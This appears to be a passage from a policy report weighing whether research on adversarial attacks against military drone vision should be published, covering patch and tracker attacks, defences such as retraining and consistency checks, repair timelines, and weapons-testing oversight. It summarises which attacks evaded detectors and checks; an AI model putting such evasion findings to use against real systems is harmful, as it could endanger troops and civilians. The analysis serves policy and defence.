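Neither of these two effects has been measured, so it would be a mistake to pick a number between them. An army can, however, find out whether the opponent has obtained the vehicle.

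### Captured drones and published teardowns

The RAND team ran a small experiment on what inside knowledge is worth to an attacker. They trained an image classifier that was right 73 per cent of the time, and then attacked it with different amounts of information:

| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The complete model | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
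| Its training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

An attacker who stole the whole model lowered its accuracy by only ten points more than one who knew nothing about it. The experiment is too limited to show that a captured drone hardly matters. It used tiny digital images, any wrong answer counted as a success, and the attacker's own model was fairly similar to the target. Zhang and colleagues presented the experiment as an illustration and urged the Pentagon to repeat it with real systems. In the tests on drones and cars, attacks on unknown products were much less successful than attacks on known models.

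Wrecks are plentiful in Ukraine, and investigators have published a good deal about them. In 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, described 27 Russian weapons and at least 450 foreign-made components inside them. Ukraine's military intelligence agency keeps a public database of such parts. In June 2025 the agency published details of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can search for targets by itself, and identified its computer as an Nvidia module on a Chinese circuit board.

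The main purpose of these teardowns is to help governments stop the supply of parts. A reader can also use a parts list to estimate roughly how large a model the drone can run and how sharp its pictures are, but can learn little about when the model fails. The people holding the wreck can learn far more. They can try to copy the model from the computer's memory, which DARPA regards as a realistic step for its own red team. If encryption prevents that but the tracker still runs, they can hold printed sheets in front of the camera one at a time and record what happens.

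A captured drone may be most valuable to the opponent as a way to test which of 30 attack ideas work without waiting for the army to fly over again. Once an R-7 has come down more or less intact in enemy territory, suppressing a university paper does much less to protect other R-7s. Retraining the tracker can restore some of that protection, since the wreck contains the old version.

### Tyres on bombers

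Armies also try countermeasures without drawing on published research. In 2023, satellite pictures showed car tyres spread over the wings of Russian Tu-95 bombers at Engels air base. Many observers took them for improvised armour against small drones. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, offered another explanation, saying that many computer-vision models have trouble recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings.

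It is still unclear whether the Russians intended this, and no one has published a proper test of the tyres. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones struck bombers that had tyres on them, but people steered those drones for at least part of the flight, so the raid doesn't show whether tyres confuse a machine. The tyres do fit one of the RAND report's main findings, that cheap methods that don't use machine learning are often more practical than computed patterns. An opponent who thinks of covering an aircraft with tyres probably doesn't need published research to think of similar methods, such as covering a truck with a sheet.

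### Military camouflage in the open literature

Published research might still help an opponent turn a crude attack into an effective one. In *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, Wise and Plested (2022) tried to hide aircraft from a detector with computed patches that people would also find hard to notice. The detector's score for finding the aircraft was 99.99 per cent without a patch, 68.64 per cent with a plain white patch and 69.54 per cent with a plain black one. The computed patch reduced it to 6.71 per cent.

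If those figures held outdoors, the published method would be far more useful to an army than plain paint. But Wise and Plested used only five photographs and one detector, whose workings they knew completely. They made a separate patch for each photograph and printed none of them. A military reader would have to do most of the practical work again.

Wise and Plested built their code on the public Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and put it online. A Dutch defence research organisation had already published work on using patches to hide military aircraft from drone surveillance, but Wise and Plested considered those patches too large and conspicuous to be practical. Researchers at China's Academy of Military Science have published a way of painting a whole car so that detectors miss it. In the United States, Khazraei and colleagues published the full algorithm for their simulated attack, although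 the military partly funded their work.

Researchers in many countries, including China, publish this kind of work, which strengthens the 1982 panel's case against restricting general methods. The same reasoning doesn't apply to facts about a particular army's drone, which foreign universities are unlikely to have.

### AI systems that look for flaws

The 2017 rediscovery estimates describe human researchers, but AI systems now do some of the searching. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software, using ordinary tools and no special instructions. That December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced separate discoveries of cryptographic weaknesses, which are even more relevant here. If rival laboratories run similar models on the same public code, they will probably find the same flaws more often than people did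 in 2017.

It is less certain how far this applies to perception systems. A model that can write software can read a paper, rebuild withheld code and design patterns against every open tracker in turn. This removes much of the protection that came from the work being tedious. An opponent still needs something to test the patterns on. A consumer drone costs little, but testing against the R-7 requires a wrecked one, so AI help makes physical control of the vehicles more important.

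### What a method, code and a named result each add

A general method adds the least for an opponent with competent engineers, who can already read similar work from several countries. The tests on cars also suggest that most of the attacks they try will fail on a system they haven't seen. A new kind of attack is a partial exception, because publishing it shows that it can work. Few people would have spent money on trying to move a tracker from one person to another with sound before someone had done it.

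Code saves time, but a good team can evidently do without it. None of the three attacks that Wang and colleagues tested had public code, so they rebuilt all three from the papers. On the academic models, their versions succeeded in 60.5, 84.5 and 98.7 per cent of cases, compared with 63.5, 60.5 and 98.8 per cent for the originals. They had advice from all three original research groups, however, which an enemy laboratory would find harder to get. Withholding code therefore delays experts and may stop amateurs. It does not affect how well an attack transfers, and the rebuilt attacks still failed on most of the cars.

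A published result that names the product saves an opponent the search for an attack that works. Someone who picked one of the 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern at random would have a 1 in 15 chance of getting one that works, while someone who knew the right combination could expect it to work almost every time, at least until the maker changed the software. Wang and colleagues seem to have had this in mind. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they listed five car models and said they had tested four of them, but did not say which car had missed the stop signs.

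A published attack helps an opponent more when the same result would have been harder to get without it. For the Plover 2, the civilian drone in the running example, publication saves an opponent a little money and perhaps a week. For the R-7, it saves the opponent from having to capture a working one.

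## Whether a known flaw can be fixed

An opponent can use a published attack as soon as they can make it work, but an army benefits only if someone fixes the flaw. Supporters of publication often assume that exposing a flaw leads to a fix, and supporters of secrecy assume that silence gives the army time to make one. Both assumptions come from ordinary software, where a fix nearly always exists.

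### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

AI researchers argued over OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI called it an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a phrase from computer security, and critics answered with another idea from that field, that obscurity protects nobody. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned against borrowing such ideas without checking that they fit. Software makers can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and reaches most users automatically.

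Other fields lack these advantages. Shevlane and Dafoe cite a researcher who showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He knew of no simple and complete remedy except to give up master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world.

Their framework resembles Swire's model but breaks the attackers' and defenders' gains into separate questions. For attackers, it asks whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication helps most in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", where people are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves. For defenders, it asks the same two questions and three more, about who will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and what it costs to spread. The table applies the defenders' questions to the running example:

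| Question | A memory error in the Plover 2, a civilian drone | A printed sheet that defeats the R-7, an army scout drone |
|---|---|---|
| Would the defenders have known anyway? | Perhaps not, since software has many hidden bugs | They know the general weakness, but perhaps not when the R-7 fails |
| Can they use the finding? | Yes, an engineer can reproduce the crash | Only if the army may alter the model |
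| Will more people work on a solution? | Yes | Yes for the general method, but only cleared staff for the R-7 |
| Is there an effective solution? | Yes, a few corrected lines of code | Only a partial one |
| Can the solution spread cheaply? | Yes, as an automatic update | Copying the file is cheap, but retesting and approval are not |

Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that publishing AI research may often do more harm than good to security, mainly because AI misuse tends to exploit social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. That reason doesn't apply to a drone's tracker, which is a file that the army can replace. It is less certain that a better tracker exists for the R-7.

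They also reject a common excuse for publishing, that another team would soon publish the same thing. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want their whole field to make. This is a good rule when a field's members can agree on a policy, but it is hard to apply to attack research, where the other team may be at a Chinese military academy.

### Retraining on attacks

The most direct remedy is to retrain the model on examples of the attack. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, trained a detector on pictures containing small patches in the places where the model was most sensitive, plus faint noise over the whole image. They then attacked it with full knowledge of the defence. Their score, average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a detector for finding people without raising false alarms:

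| Detector | No attack | Printed patch | Patterned clothing | Camouflage-style clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Best of ten other defences in each attack | – | 64.4 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Earlier retraining method | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

The retrained detector resisted the clothing attack better, even though its training data did not include the clothing patterns, and it lost less than one point on ordinary photographs. Retraining took only 44 hours on eight graphics cards. But the detector still performed far worse against the clothing than it did without an attack.

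The benefit also depends heavily on the model and the training images. When Li, Zhu and colleagues trained on simple patches alone, the score against patterned clothing was only 1.6. Their full method raised the score of a different type of detector to only 16.8 against the same clothing. They did not test the YOLO family, which are fast detectors that suit small onboard computers. The method starts from a partly hardened network, and nobody had released one for YOLO.

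Retraining against one kind of attack may do nothing against another. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, retrained a YOLO detector on patched stop signs. The success rate of one attack on stop signs fell from 73 to 19 per cent. But the success rate of one patch that hides people fell only from 69 to 68 per cent, and that of another rose from 59 to 65 per cent. An army that retrains the R-7 on the sheet in a university's paper may therefore stop that sheet from working but remain exposed to a different one.

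Published attacks can reduce this problem by giving defenders more examples to train on. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 94,000 images with 94 types of patch and used some of them to retrain existing defences. Average precision rose by about 15 points. Against a patch absent from the training data, one defence improved from 4 to 71 and another only from 18 to 22. This is some of the best evidence that publishing attack methods helps defenders, though the study did not require anyone to publish the weaknesses of a military vehicle.

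### Random variation and erased patches

For each frame, Wu and colleagues' defence randomly generates up to ten slightly different detectors, so an attacker can't know in advance which ones a patch must fool. They put a patch on a stop sign on a private road and drove a camera towards it. Without a defence, the patch hid the sign in every frame between 8 and 4 metres away. With all ten detectors running, the attack succeeded in 2.5 per cent of frames on average over the whole approach. The defence was less effective in an external security challenge with a different camera, where it reduced one patch's success rate from about 76 to 31 per cent.

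The ten detectors cut the speed of an onboard computer from 66.9 frames a second to 5.4. A drone flying at 15 metres a second would travel almost 3 metres between processed frames. A second version runs the extra detectors only when a tracked object suddenly disappears. It works at nearly full speed in normal use and averages 13.9 frames a second under attack, but it can't protect an object that the drone has never detected.

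An attacker who knew everything except the random numbers raised the success rate only from 19.5 to 25.7 per cent. This result is encouraging, but Wu and colleagues designed the test themselves, and the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 had also passed their inventors' tests.

Other defences try to find the patch and erase it. Zheng and colleagues compared 11 defences on 11 detectors. The average score under attack was 31 without a defence and 77 with the best one, which took 71 milliseconds per image. Attackers who knew the defences could get past many of them. One defence of this type remained relatively effective, but it took about 30 seconds per image and sometimes misidentified people as patches in outdoor tests.

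Some designers are developing defences for small computers. *PatchBlock* (2026) tested a lightweight defence on two embedded boards and a laptop. On the laptop, the defence raised one image classifier's accuracy under attack from zero to 77.9 per cent. Classifying a whole picture is easier than finding a truck in one, so this result doesn't show how well the defence would work on the R-7.

### Guarantees

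A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can defeat it. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes one such defence, ObjectSeeker, which covers different parts of the picture in turn and runs the detector on what remains. If a cover hides the whole patch, the detector can find the object in that version. The method reduces performance on ordinary pictures by only about 1 per cent.

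The proof covers only certain objects and patches. Zheng and colleagues note that the defence needs assumptions about the number and size of the patches, and it scored lower in their tests than several defences without a guarantee. Wu and colleagues found that it did little against patches that overlap the object. Hiding such a patch, for example a sheet on a truck's roof, may take a cover so large that it also hides much of the object.

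ObjectSeeker also took almost 97 times as long as the plain detector. At that rate, the onboard computer in Wu and colleagues' tests would process about 0.7 frames a second, or one every 22 metres for the same drone. *CertMask* (2025) reduces the computation that certified defences need, but for classifiers rather than detectors.

Defences for trackers are further behind. Xie and colleagues, whose umbrella drew drones towards its holder, knew of no certified defence or attack-based retraining method for trackers that follow a single object. One defence made for such trackers cleans each picture repeatedly before the tracker uses it, which they judged too slow for a drone in flight. Where the R-7's weakness is in its tracker, a hardened detector may help only if the software can use it to check the tracker's box.

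### Consistency checks

An engineer can add software that checks for implausible results instead of hardening the model. According to Zhang and colleagues, such checks work because attackers often can't control an error precisely or sustain it from frame to frame.

Xie and colleagues tested whether an attacker could fix these faults. One check, PercepGuard, tests whether a tracked box moves like the kind of object it is supposed to contain. It detected their ordinary attack in 60.7 per cent of cases, but in only 2.8 per cent after they redesigned the pattern to produce plausible movement. The redesign usually reduced the attack's effectiveness by less than ten points.

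A stricter check, VOGUES, still detected the redesigned attack 52.4 per cent of the time. But it also flagged a plain umbrella 66.3 per cent of the time, so an operator who relied on it would get frequent false alarms when people carried umbrellas in the rain. A third check, which compares the drone's movements with a prediction, missed the attack at every setting tested.

These checks still have some value for the R-7, because an opponent can't design around a check without knowing which one the aircraft uses. The army therefore has a reason to keep the details of its defences secret even when the general method of attack is public.

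### A second sensor

Adding radar to a camera might seem to avoid the problem entirely, since a printed pattern does not change a truck's distance or speed. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five camera-radar systems. They disturbed the camera images in eight ways and the radar data in three, but only one sensor at a time.

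Moderate disturbances to the camera caused severe errors in detecting objects and estimating distance, even though the radar data were intact. Disturbing the radar had much less effect. The systems relied mainly on the camera, because its pictures contain far more detail than the sparse radar returns. Zhou and colleagues used simulated blur and lens distortion rather than printed patches, so their results don't show how often a patterned sheet would succeed. But they show that adding radar to the R-7 isn't enough unless the software also detects when the camera has become unreliable and gives the radar more weight.

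Adding a second sensor also makes an attack harder but does not rule it out. Zhang and colleagues describe a physical object designed to evade a camera and a lidar at the same time.

The army can partly repair detectors in 2026. Even a partial repair can be useful, since an attacker usually has to hide a truck for many frames in a row. In Wu and colleagues' driving simulator, cars with their defence missed no stop signs with adversarial patches at speeds up to 35 km/h. For trackers, the army would probably have to rely more on operators, flying heights and other precautions.

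### From a corrected model to a corrected aircraft

Even a good repair protects nobody until it is on the vehicle. For the R-7, that takes five steps:

1. The army collects new pictures of trucks with and without patterned sheets, at different heights and in different weather. It needs footage from the R-7's own camera, which may belong to the contractor.
2. The contractor retrains the model. If the PBCAT figures are typical, the computing takes days.
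3. Testers check the new model against the sheet, against other attacks and on ordinary missions, because retraining can introduce new errors. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the sheet defeats the drone less than 5 per cent of the time, they need 59 flights in a row without a failure (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). Repeating this at three heights takes 177.
4. An official accepts the remaining risk and approves the release. For an armed drone, this may require a new safety review.
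5. Crews install the file. Some aircraft will be in storage or with allies, and each one remains vulnerable until somebody updates it.

The computing is probably the shortest of these steps, but an organisation can also shorten the others considerably. The Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the Pentagon adopt commercial technology, reported that its project AMMO cut the time needed to update the mine-recognition models for the US Navy's underwater drones from about six months to a matter of days.

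Armed forces at war have to move at roughly that speed. The British government said in June 2025 that drone technology in Ukraine was evolving every six weeks on average. That figure covers radios and airframes as well as software, so it doesn't measure how long it takes to repair a vision model. The opponent adapts just as quickly. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that a guided artillery shell hit its targets about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after Russian jamming units had adapted, the rate was 6 per cent.

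Peacetime targets are much slower. Britain's 2025 defence review allows up to a year just to sign a contract for an upgrade. Under Pentagon rules, dedicated software programmes should deliver new capability at least once a year. The Government Accountability Office found in 2025 that the expected wait for a first usable version of major American weapons not yet delivered was almost 12 years. These figures measure different things, but a repair that needs a new contract could easily take years.

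Ukraine has advantages that other armies can't easily copy. Drone makers hear about failures directly from crews, and there is plenty of footage. Reuters reported in 2024 that one Ukrainian system had collected two million hours of battlefield video. Small attack drones also last such a short time that a maker can put the new model in the next batch instead of updating drones already in service. An army that expects to keep the R-7 for ten years has to update every aircraft, and in peacetime it has less reason to accept a hurried test.

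### The Predator's open video feeds

The history of the American Predator drone shows how long a military may leave a flaw open even when a complete fix exists. Predators flying over Bosnia in the 1990s transmitted unencrypted video that anyone with a suitable receiver could watch. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2009 that US officials had known about this since the Bosnian campaign but had assumed that local opponents wouldn't know how to exploit it. In 2004, officers working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff discussed the danger that Russia or China might intercept and alter the video.

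In late 2008, American forces in Iraq found recorded drone video on a captured fighter's laptop, and in July 2009 they found more on other laptops. Fighters had recorded it with SkyGrabber, a $26 program for capturing satellite downloads. The fighters could watch the drones' video feeds, but officials saw no sign that they could steer the aircraft.

Encryption would have prevented the interception of drone video feeds, but the Pentagon would have had to change the aircraft, the ground stations and the receivers that soldiers carried. It began to secure the signals only in 2009. In 2012, *Wired* reported that at most half of the Predators and the larger Reapers had fully encrypted feeds, and that the work would continue until 2014.

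The case is strong evidence against the claim that secrecy helps by allowing time for repairs. The Pentagon had more than ten years and used little of that time. An army would have even less reason to hurry if the flaw were one a model had learned in training, because the available fix is only partial.

Publicity had not worked either. In 2002, John Locker, a British satellite enthusiast, told the press that he could watch live video from American surveillance aircraft over the Balkans on his home equipment. He had spent months trying to warn the military. His story made international news, but the Predators continued to transmit openly. The Pentagon seems to have finally acted because it had proof that an enemy was using the flaw. This is only one case, and it is well known because it went badly. Outsiders rarely hear about it when an army repairs a secret flaw in time.

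### How long a secret repair may take

A simple calculation shows when secrecy leaves an army safer than publication. Suppose that an opponent who has not been told about a flaw finds it at a constant rate of *λ* per year. The probability that they know about it after *t* years is *1 − e^(−λt)*. Adding up this probability over the whole repair time *T* gives the expected exposure, meaning the average time for which the opponent knows about a flaw that still works:

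*E = ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λt)) dt = T − (1 − e^(−λT)) / λ*

With an illustrative rate of 0.2 a year, the opponent takes five years on average to find the flaw. A two-year repair then leaves

*E = 2 − (1 − e^(−0.4)) / 0.2 ≈ 0.35 years*

and a five-year repair leaves

*E = 5 − (1 − e^(−1)) / 0.2 ≈ 1.84 years*.

Exposure grows much faster than repair time because the opponent is most likely to know about the flaw in the later years.

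If a researcher publishes the flaw, the opponent knows about it from the first day. Suppose the publicity forces the army to finish the repair in six months. The exposure is then 0.5 years, which is worse than with a secret two-year repair but much better than with a secret five-year one. Setting *E* equal to 0.5 shows that publication leaves the army less exposed if a secret repair would take longer than about 2.4 years.

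The result depends on the discovery rate, which nobody has measured for learned weaknesses. RAND's estimate for ordinary software, 5.7 per cent in the first year, corresponds to a rate of about 0.06:

| Discovery rate per year | Average time until the opponent finds the flaw | Break-even repair time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 17 years | 4.3 years |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1.2 years |

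How quickly publication forces a repair matters just as much. If the repair takes a year instead of six months, the break-even time at a rate of 0.2 rises to about 3.5 years. If no repair is possible and the R-7 stays in service for ten years, publication exposes it for all ten, and secrecy would reduce the expected exposure by about 4.3 years. The case for secrecy is therefore stronger when a flaw cannot be repaired, provided that the army takes other precautions in the meantime.

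A private warning with a deadline is better than either option if it works. If the army completes the repair within six months, before the researcher publishes, the expected exposure is only about 0.02 years, or nine days. But for the R-7, such a deadline would not be a credible threat.

The model uses a constant discovery rate, although the rate would jump if the opponent captured an R-7. It gives a year of peace the same weight as a year of war, and it assumes that the opponent can use a published attack immediately and that the repair works completely. It also leaves out the Plover's civilian owners, who might learn from the publication that their own drones have the same weakness. Most importantly, it assumes that publication leads to a quick repair, which didn't happen after Locker's story in 2002.

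## What restrictions cost in oversight and research

An army that keeps a flaw secret gains time to repair it, but somebody has to check that it does the repair. If the public can't check, that job falls to testers, auditors, lawyers and legislators, who need staff and access to do it. Restrictions may also slow research by discouraging people from working on a subject or by leaving mistakes uncorrected. The evidence on oversight is better because auditors have counted posts and programmes, while much of the evidence on research consists of people describing their concerns.

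### Two editions of one test report

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to check whether new weapons work under realistic conditions. It added live-fire testing to the office's duties in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The office sends Congress an annual report, which was public for decades.

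In December 2021 Raymond O'Toole, then the office's acting head, announced a second edition of the fiscal 2021 report, which would contain controlled unclassified information and go only to lawmakers and Pentagon staff. He wanted to give them "details that shouldn't wind up in our adversaries' hands" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs, raising transparency concerns*, 2021). Breaking Defense (2022) reported that the public edition, released the next month, lacked performance data on more than 20 programmes, including a Marine Corps helicopter and the Navy's newest aircraft carriers. House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022) complained that the office had "significantly watered down" the public text.

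The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, soon obtained a copy of the controlled edition, and Inside Defense posted it beside the public one.

The office went back to a single public report a year later. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's annual weapon test report reverses classification, details major program challenges* (2023) reports that Nickolas Guertin, the office's new director, said he had consulted Congress but still defended the two editions as a way to tell legislators more. He had a point, because officials who may write only one report, and must publish it, can leave sensitive details out. The law also allows a restricted edition if Congress receives an unclassified one at the same time, so the disagreement is over how much the public edition may omit.

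The single report published in January 2023 shows how specific a public text can be. It reported that soldiers who tested a headset with a built-in display complained of nausea, poor vision in low light and difficulty telling friend from foe. A comparable entry on the R-7, the army scout drone in the running example, could state that the drone sometimes loses trucks under printed patterns but omit the height at which this happens. Neither the critics nor the defenders of the controlled edition seem to have documented a repair it delayed or an enemy success it prevented.

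### Fewer testers, and less to read about autonomous systems

In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the office to cut its staff. It went from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later examined the effects. The units most relevant to unmanned vehicles recovered only some of their posts, as an appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows:

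| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Part of that fall is harmless, since the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of the programmes. The office dropped others because it decided they no longer needed oversight. The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on programmes in areas they did not know well, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. The cuts in posts and programmes are measured, but the higher risk is the staff's professional judgement, and GAO did not name a weapon that had failed because of the cuts.

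DOT&E's latest report, the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), still gives useful totals. Testers could judge the effectiveness of 11 systems and found 4 effective, or 36 per cent, compared with 53 per cent over the previous nine years. With only 11 systems, that difference could easily be due to chance. In 10 of the year's 28 evaluations, testers did not have enough data from early testing for a full verdict on the system.

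Readers learn much less about how well autonomous vehicles perceive their surroundings. One entry describes an Army programme for small drones that a larger aircraft launches in flight. The drones are meant to find and report threats, act as decoys, work in swarms and redistribute tasks among themselves when one is lost, without an operator directing each step. The testers put the programme on their list in February 2023. The Army cancelled the planned demonstration because the technology was immature, then moved the work to a faster purchasing route, and the testers took it off the list in July 2025. The public entry therefore explains what the drones are supposed to do but contains no results.

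Fast purchasing routes can remove a drone from the testers' oversight even if nothing is classified, and new drones are natural candidates for these routes. In February 2026 the testers' office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on the Pentagon's main fast route, according to Senator Warren's office (2026), which cited GAO. The testers also wrote that they needed more people skilled in software integration and data analysis to measure the risks of systems that use AI.

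On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports. Defense News reported that a Pentagon official said foreign adversaries could use AI tools to turn such material into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The worry that harmless facts can become harmful when combined is familiar, but AI makes it more serious because a model can compare thousands of pages in minutes.

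The removal did almost nothing to protect the old reports, though. POGO found that many of the files still opened at their direct addresses on 17 August, and it published its own collection. Opponents had already had years to copy the reports, so the people most affected were journalists, voters and congressional staff. The removal may also have broken the law. POGO cited one statute that requires an unclassified annual report and another that requires the Pentagon to post reports to Congress on a public website.

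### Auditing weapons without naming them

GAO has reported weapon flaws publicly while restricting the details. In October 2018 it published a review of cybersecurity tests that the Pentagon had run on its weapons between 2012 and 2017. Testers had found serious vulnerabilities in nearly every system under development that they examined, often with simple tools. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. In another case, the programme had corrected only 1 of 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment. The public report named no weapon, and GAO offered Congress the details in a classified briefing.

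Oversight needs information like the figure of 1 in 20, which an attacker can hardly use. The figure shows that somebody knew about the flaws and left most of them in place. Even without a clearance, a legislator can act on it by asking for the same figure for every programme. An army could report on perception in the same way, for example by publishing how many weaknesses its red teams found in a year, how many it repaired or mitigated, and how many stayed open for more than 12 months.

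A bare count of flaws does not distinguish a trivial flaw from one that could lose a battle, and a programme can improve its score by closing the easy cases first. The count also does not help the crew of a particular aircraft, who have to hear about the aircraft's weakness through their own chain of command.

GAO found that classification made it hard for programme offices to share what they had learned about vulnerabilities, so one office might not hear that another had already found the same problem. This could also happen if two services buy the same tracker and each classifies its own test results.

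### The Army memo on a command network

In September 2025 the Army's chief technology officer wrote in an internal memo that a prototype of its new command network was "very high risk". Anduril, Palantir and other companies were building the network, called Next Generation Command and Control, to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The Army could not control which users saw what, see what they were doing or confirm that the software was secure. One application had 25 serious code flaws, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment.

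Reuters reported on the leaked memo in early October. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, replied that the memo was part of a normal process for sorting and reducing vulnerabilities. Army officials also said they had since dealt with the problems. Anduril said the memo described an outdated state of the project, and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform.

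If so, the Army's own process worked, and the leak did not cause the repair. The memo is evidence that officials sometimes record bad news bluntly in private, and they may be less blunt if they expect to read it in the press. But the public had heard mainly about the project's promise, and after the leak the legislators funding it could ask about access controls. The leak revealed no working attack, although it did show opponents that the prototype was worth probing. Outsiders still can't check whether the repairs were complete. The Army could have let them judge by publishing a short statement confirming that an independent team had repeated the tests and giving the number of serious flaws still open.

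### What a legal reviewer needs to know

A perception failure may endanger civilians, who have no army to warn them. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions is meant to catch such problems early. It requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol. The United States has not, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of its weapons since 1974.

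The Protocol forbids, for example, attacks with a weapon that its users can't direct at a specific military target. A drone that only watches a border may fall outside Article 36. But if the R-7 picks out targets for artillery, a careful government would review it, and the government's lawyers would have to ask how often the R-7 mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one.

A small error rate can be misleading here. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles use a road and 20 of them are army trucks. The R-7 marks 19 of the 20 correctly, and it wrongly marks 1 per cent of the 980 civilian vehicles, or about 10. The share of its marks that fall on civilians is

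*980 × 0.01 / (980 × 0.01 + 19) ≈ 34 per cent*.

Suppose that a pattern common on local tarpaulins raises the error rate to 4 per cent. The drone would then mark about 39 civilian vehicles, and the civilian share of all marked vehicles would rise to 67 per cent. A reviewer who had seen only the earlier, lower share might approve the drone on condition that an operator glances at each target, but might forbid its use on roads with civilian traffic after seeing the higher one.

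This is also a reason to take seriously attacks that make a model detect something that isn't there. An opponent could provoke such errors to discredit the army or make it waste ammunition, and the civilians in the marked vehicles would be harmed.

The lawyers don't need the instructions for making the pattern. Allies and foreign buyers need somewhat different facts:

| Who | What they need | What they can usually do without |
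|---|---|---|
| Legal reviewer | Kinds of mistake, error rates with and without deliberate deception, and whether an operator would notice | The pattern and the code that produced it |
| Ally fighting alongside | Conditions in which the drone may mark the ally's own vehicles or civilians | How the red team found the weakness |
| Export customer | Results for the version on sale, and the right to run its own tests | Results for the seller's own version |

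A foreign buyer that belongs to the Protocol has its own duty to review what it buys, and the seller's assurance is a poor substitute for test results. But the seller's secrecy and export rules may prevent the buyer from seeing those results. A buyer without its own test range then has to rely on a richer ally or on published research.

Government lawyers with clearances can still carry out a legal review when research is kept from the public, but the findings may not reach them. A red team might report a weakness to the engineers years after the lawyers approved the drone, and a retrained model might make different mistakes from the one they reviewed. Article 36 doesn't require governments to publish their reviews, and few do, so outsiders can't tell how often reviewers have missed a known flaw.

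### Cleared inspectors and closed briefings

Supporters of secrecy answer that oversight doesn't require publication. An inspector with a clearance can read the full test results and visit the range, while the public sees a summary. Legislators can hear the details in a closed session and then refuse to pay for the weapon. GAO's 2018 review, which did both, is the best evidence that this system can work.

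However, inspection works only while the inspectors have what they need, and the institution they inspect usually controls that. The 2025 reorganisation left DOT&E's staff with less access to secure rooms, which made classified work harder, according to Senator Warren's office. It also ended contract support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that kept the central collection of test data, and some testers could not access the data for about two months. Weaknesses in perception systems are likely to be classified, so testers without a secure room may be unable to examine flaws that are also hidden from the public.

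Legislators in a closed briefing may learn that a drone is unsafe but be unable to explain why they oppose it to voters, or to an outside expert who could check the army's claim. Few aides have the right clearance, and a member who hears the figures once and can't keep a copy can't easily compare them with last year's.

Closed oversight can still be useful, but someone outside it has to monitor its condition, which they can do without learning any secrets. GAO told the public how many testers were left and how many programmes they covered, and Congress can use those numbers to judge whether a promise of closed oversight is credible.

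### Cryptography papers at the National Security Agency

The closest precedent for restricting open research on attacks is in cryptography. Academics began to publish in the field in the 1970s, when the National Security Agency (NSA) had largely had it to itself. An NSA employee warned a professional society in 1977 that its conferences might break the arms export rules. The next year, the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and lifted it after protests.

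The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for an agreement. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened a study group that included researchers and the agency's lawyer. In February 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send the NSA their manuscripts on cryptography before publication. The agency would promptly point out anything it considered harmful, and an advisory committee could hear disputes. Authors could still publish against the agency's advice. Davida, who sat on the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would harm the field.

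The agency asked for changes in only a small share of the papers it received. The field grew quickly during the 1980s, and the general decline that Davida feared did not happen. But researchers could ignore the scheme without legal risk, so its record is weak evidence of what a compulsory scheme would have done. The record also omits anyone who chose another subject.

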